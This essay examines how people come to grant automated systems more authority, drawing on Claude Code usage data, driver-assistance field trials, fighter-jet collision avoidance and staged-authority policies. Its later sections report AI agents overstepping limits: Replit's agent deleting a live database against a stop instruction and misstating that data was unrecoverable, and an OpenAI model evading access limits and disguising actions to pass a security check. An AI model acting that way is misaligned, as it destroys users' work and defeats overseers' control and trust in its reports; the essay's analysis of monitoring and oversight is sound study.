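People sometimes interrupt when nothing has gone wrong. Claude, the model behind the agent, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent people already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but stayed below one turn in ten.

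None of this measures trust directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they are approving. A user tired of these requests might turn on automatic approval without trusting the agent more. Some of the increase may also come from people discovering the setting, since everyone starts with it off.

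The users who stay are also a selected group. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 always use automatic approval while 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, although nobody has changed their behavior. The real figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more and was hardly typical. Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could test for this effect by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

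The study doesn't show whether experienced users also handed over riskier work. The closest evidence comes from a separate sample of about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't tell how experienced the people behind these actions were, so the sample can't show whether anyone moved from safe tasks to dangerous ones.

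It does show that people were less involved in complex tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But a complex task isn't necessarily a high-stakes one. Writing a compiler, for example, takes an agent so many steps that approving each one is impractical, yet a compiler that doesn't work may harm nobody.

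Anthropic also argues that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in early January, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

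METR's estimate assumes a 50 percent success rate and comes from tests where failure had no real consequences. A 50 percent chance is good enough only when a success gains at least as much as a failure loses, so a programmer who gives the agent less autonomy than the estimate suggests may be weighing the risks sensibly rather than being slow to trust it. Programmers can also usually test the agent's work before they release it, so they face fewer unclear cases than the office manager with her letter. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

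### Drivers who watch less

A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a driver on a motorway faces serious stakes from the first minute. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars with *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible and ready to take over. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, filmed 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks in Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist. They counted drivers as distracted when they were handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reading or reaching for something. On motorways and similar roads, the share of driving time with such distractions was:

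| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a fortnight without trouble made drivers complacent. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7 percent is about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. The increase in group A was not statistically significant.

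The drivers' total use of Pilot Assist also fell, from 22 hours in the first fortnight to under ten in the second, while manual driving fell only from 46 hours to 40. People therefore relied on the system less in that they switched it on less often, but two of the groups relied on it more in that they paid less attention when it was on. Perhaps drivers who had doubts stopped using it, leaving the most relaxed drivers in the data.

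Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start, rather than only after weeks of good experience with the system. They had newer software and did far more motorway driving. Their training stressed the benefits of the automation and began with a researcher demonstrating it, whereas groups A and B heard mostly about its limits and when to use it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that heavy driving on the roads where the system works well may have brought the inattention on sooner. The training seems at least as likely an explanation.

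The public summary of this work, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the second two weeks, but the study's hours and percentages imply that groups A and B were slightly less distracted with Pilot Assist over the whole month.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper, reported the same growing inattention, but its ten drivers were group A, so it is not separate evidence. IIHS has also revised the paper's figures. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS reported that the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist, replacing an original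 figure of 12 that came from a comparison with manual driving. Either number is large partly because the starting point was so low. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of the time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2 percent in the second, which is less than four minutes in all.

A second trial reported by IIHS shows more clearly what drivers learn. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. If Autopilot sensed no hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then sounded increasingly loud alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and disabled the feature for the rest of the trip. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

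Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, but the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. The exact size of that fall is unreliable, because there were only 72 escalations and one driver caused 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout. Drivers looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder, and had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel to silence it. Anyone who saw only the escalation rate would wrongly conclude that they were becoming more careful. The office manager could learn the same habit with a "confirm payment" button.

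Both trials are evidence that supervision can weaken during an uneventful period even when a mistake could kill someone. But people used the same car on the same kinds of road throughout, so the stakes did not rise as they gained experience, and the trials don't show drivers carrying confidence from a safer task to a more dangerous one. The researchers also analysed behaviour rather than ratings of trust, so it is unclear how much trust contributed to the weaker supervision.

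### Pilots and a rescue most of them never see

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands control back. Pilots get almost no experience of the system doing the task they rely on it for, whereas drivers get hours of such experience with partial automation. Trust matters because pilots can switch the system off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about what had made them trust it.

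The most important factor was that the system did not interfere when pilots were in no danger. Earlier systems had only sounded warnings, which produced false alarms and were useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness. To avoid interfering too early, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The system's *nuisance budget* is the time between the last comfortable moment to pull up and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Pilots do not experience the system as a nuisance if it acts within that time.

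Ordinary flying can reveal only one of the system's two possible errors. A pilot notices at once if it pulls up for no reason, but she would see it fail to pull up only if she were about to crash. After 500 flights in which it never activated, she has learned that it rarely pulls up needlessly, but not whether it would prevent a crash.

The Air Force filled this gap by testing the dangerous event itself. According to Air Combat Command, the testing that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that puts the failure rate below about 1 in 550, at least for approaches like those in the tests. Lyons and colleagues report that seeing the system in action was a key source of the test pilots' trust. The pilots also trusted it because a pair of arrows on their display closed together as it prepared to act, and because its manoeuvre was one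 they already trained to fly.

Most operational pilots had to rely on other people's experience instead. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had four confirmed rescues. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later credited it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and concluded that they generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware, and were reassured by the lives it had saved. A rescue is strong evidence because it shows the system doing what pilots need it to do. But rescue stories may give too favourable an impression, because when the system fails to prevent a crash, the pilot often doesn't survive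 to describe it.

Leaving the system on is weak evidence that a pilot trusts it. If it never interferes without cause, keeping it on has no downside, so even a small chance of rescue justifies doing so, much as anyone should let the table-clearing robot try a bottle. A pilot would need far more trust to fly lower or more aggressively because she believed the system would save her. Lyons and colleagues warn of this misuse and suggest the arrows could encourage it, because they show how much room is left. Ho and colleagues also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. Trusting the system could then put pilots in danger more often.

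The stakes did not rise in steps for these pilots either. They were high from the beginning, and rehearsals and reports of rescues took the place of a record on low-stakes tasks. The interviews provide only the pilots' own accounts of their reasons, and the Air Force did not introduce the system differently to some pilots to see whether their trust developed differently.

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot in control. They described how changing circumstances altered both people's trust in the machine and how much trust they needed before relying on it. But flight tests usually become more demanding as they go on, so experience, difficulty and stakes tend to increase together, and a case study cannot separate their effects.

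### Failures after a good start

Replit sells a programming tool with an agent that builds software from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent over a week building an application with it and posted enthusiastically about his progress. Then he reported that the agent had deleted his live production database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

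This single case shows that a week of useful work does not guarantee that an agent will follow an instruction to stop, and that the agent's account of its own mistake may be wrong. It can't show how often such failures happen, because people whose agents left their databases intact had no incident to report. It also doesn't show that the good week made Lemkin careless, since he had just told the agent to stop making changes.

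The stakes rose in this case, though nobody seems to have decided to raise them. A command that would have set the work back a few minutes on a test copy could do serious damage once the application held live data, and the agent could still run it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones, a remedy that works whether or not users trust the agent too much.

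OpenAI took more precautions a year later. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. During that time, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got around the limits on its outside access and published them on a public website. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check.

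The model's success in mathematics was good evidence of its ability but didn't indicate whether it would stay within its limits. The earlier models' record was also misleading, because they had generally stopped when they met a restriction. The restrictions had held partly because no model had tested them hard. This model kept trying for about an hour until it found a weakness. A good record with one model may therefore be weak evidence of how a more persistent successor will behave, even when the task and the safeguards are the same.

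OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. The company then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after doing so, it reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in that time.

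This case is a better argument for limited first use than the Replit one, since the limits allowed OpenAI to find the problem before more people had access. But the early use still did some harm, because the model published its results outside the company and other people used them in their own work before OpenAI could withdraw them. OpenAI described only some of the incidents and gave no total number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can work out how often the model misbehaved, before or after the pause.

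### What has to happen before the next step

OpenAI's sequence is an example of *staged authority*, in which an organisation lets a machine do more as its record grows and restricts it again after a failure. This approach depends heavily on what the organisation counts as a good enough record.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, because it concerns the reliability of the model and its monitor together rather than users' trust. But it is limited, because safeguards that developers design around known failures should do well on those failures, and the next serious failure may be different. The model also didn't always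 repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

The severity ratings may also be unreliable. One "low-severity" action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the computer it was using, but it timed out before taking effect. If near misses are rated as minor because they caused no harm, a machine can build a good record through luck, and people already tend to forgive harmless errors.

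In Claude Code, by contrast, each user decides when to stop approving actions, and no test is required first. Users may stop because they have come to trust the agent or because they are impatient. Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Approval fatigue supports this argument, as does the Tesla trial, in which drivers learned to satisfy the reminder without paying attention. Anthropic would rather users be able to monitor the agent and intervene when it matters. But its figures show only that experienced users interrupt more, not that they interrupt at the right moments or catch the serious mistakes. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to oppose a rule that would slow every session.

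The agent provides some oversight itself by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

In its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in their values and conduct improves. It treats irrevocable grants of high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. This trust is the developer's, and it concerns the model's motives as well as its competence. The constitution doesn't specify a failure rate or number of trials that would justify the next step. Such a threshold would be hard to set for motives, because models can sometimes recognise a test.

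The Air Force asked for more specific evidence for its collision-avoidance system. The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The long series of test pull-ups then checked the dangerous case directly. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and moved to the F-35 in 2019. Its authority stayed limited to a few seconds of control when the pilot was otherwise likely to die. A system with such a narrow job is much easier to test thoroughly than an assistant that might receive any request.

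A rule for granting more authority needs to specify which hard cases the trials must include, as well as how many successes are required. Under a rule based only on the number of successful exercises, the Patriot crews could have qualified even though they lacked practice with friendly aircraft.

Records can also go out of date, as the National Academies committee's warning about concept drift implies. For example, dealers in the Volvo trial updated the cars' software twice during routine maintenance, without a request from the researchers and with little documentation of what had changed. After the first update, the steering stayed on in places where it used to switch off, such as curves and stretches without lane markings. A driver who had learned where the old version switched off would have been partly wrong about the new one. An organisation that widens a machine's authority based on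 its record should at least repeat the most important tests after each update.

Limits on single actions also don't control what those actions add up to. OpenAI found that each step in a long run could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so its new monitor follows the sequence. Similarly, if the office manager lets her assistant pay up to 100 euros without asking, it can pay 60,000 euros in 600 instalments unless she also caps the total.
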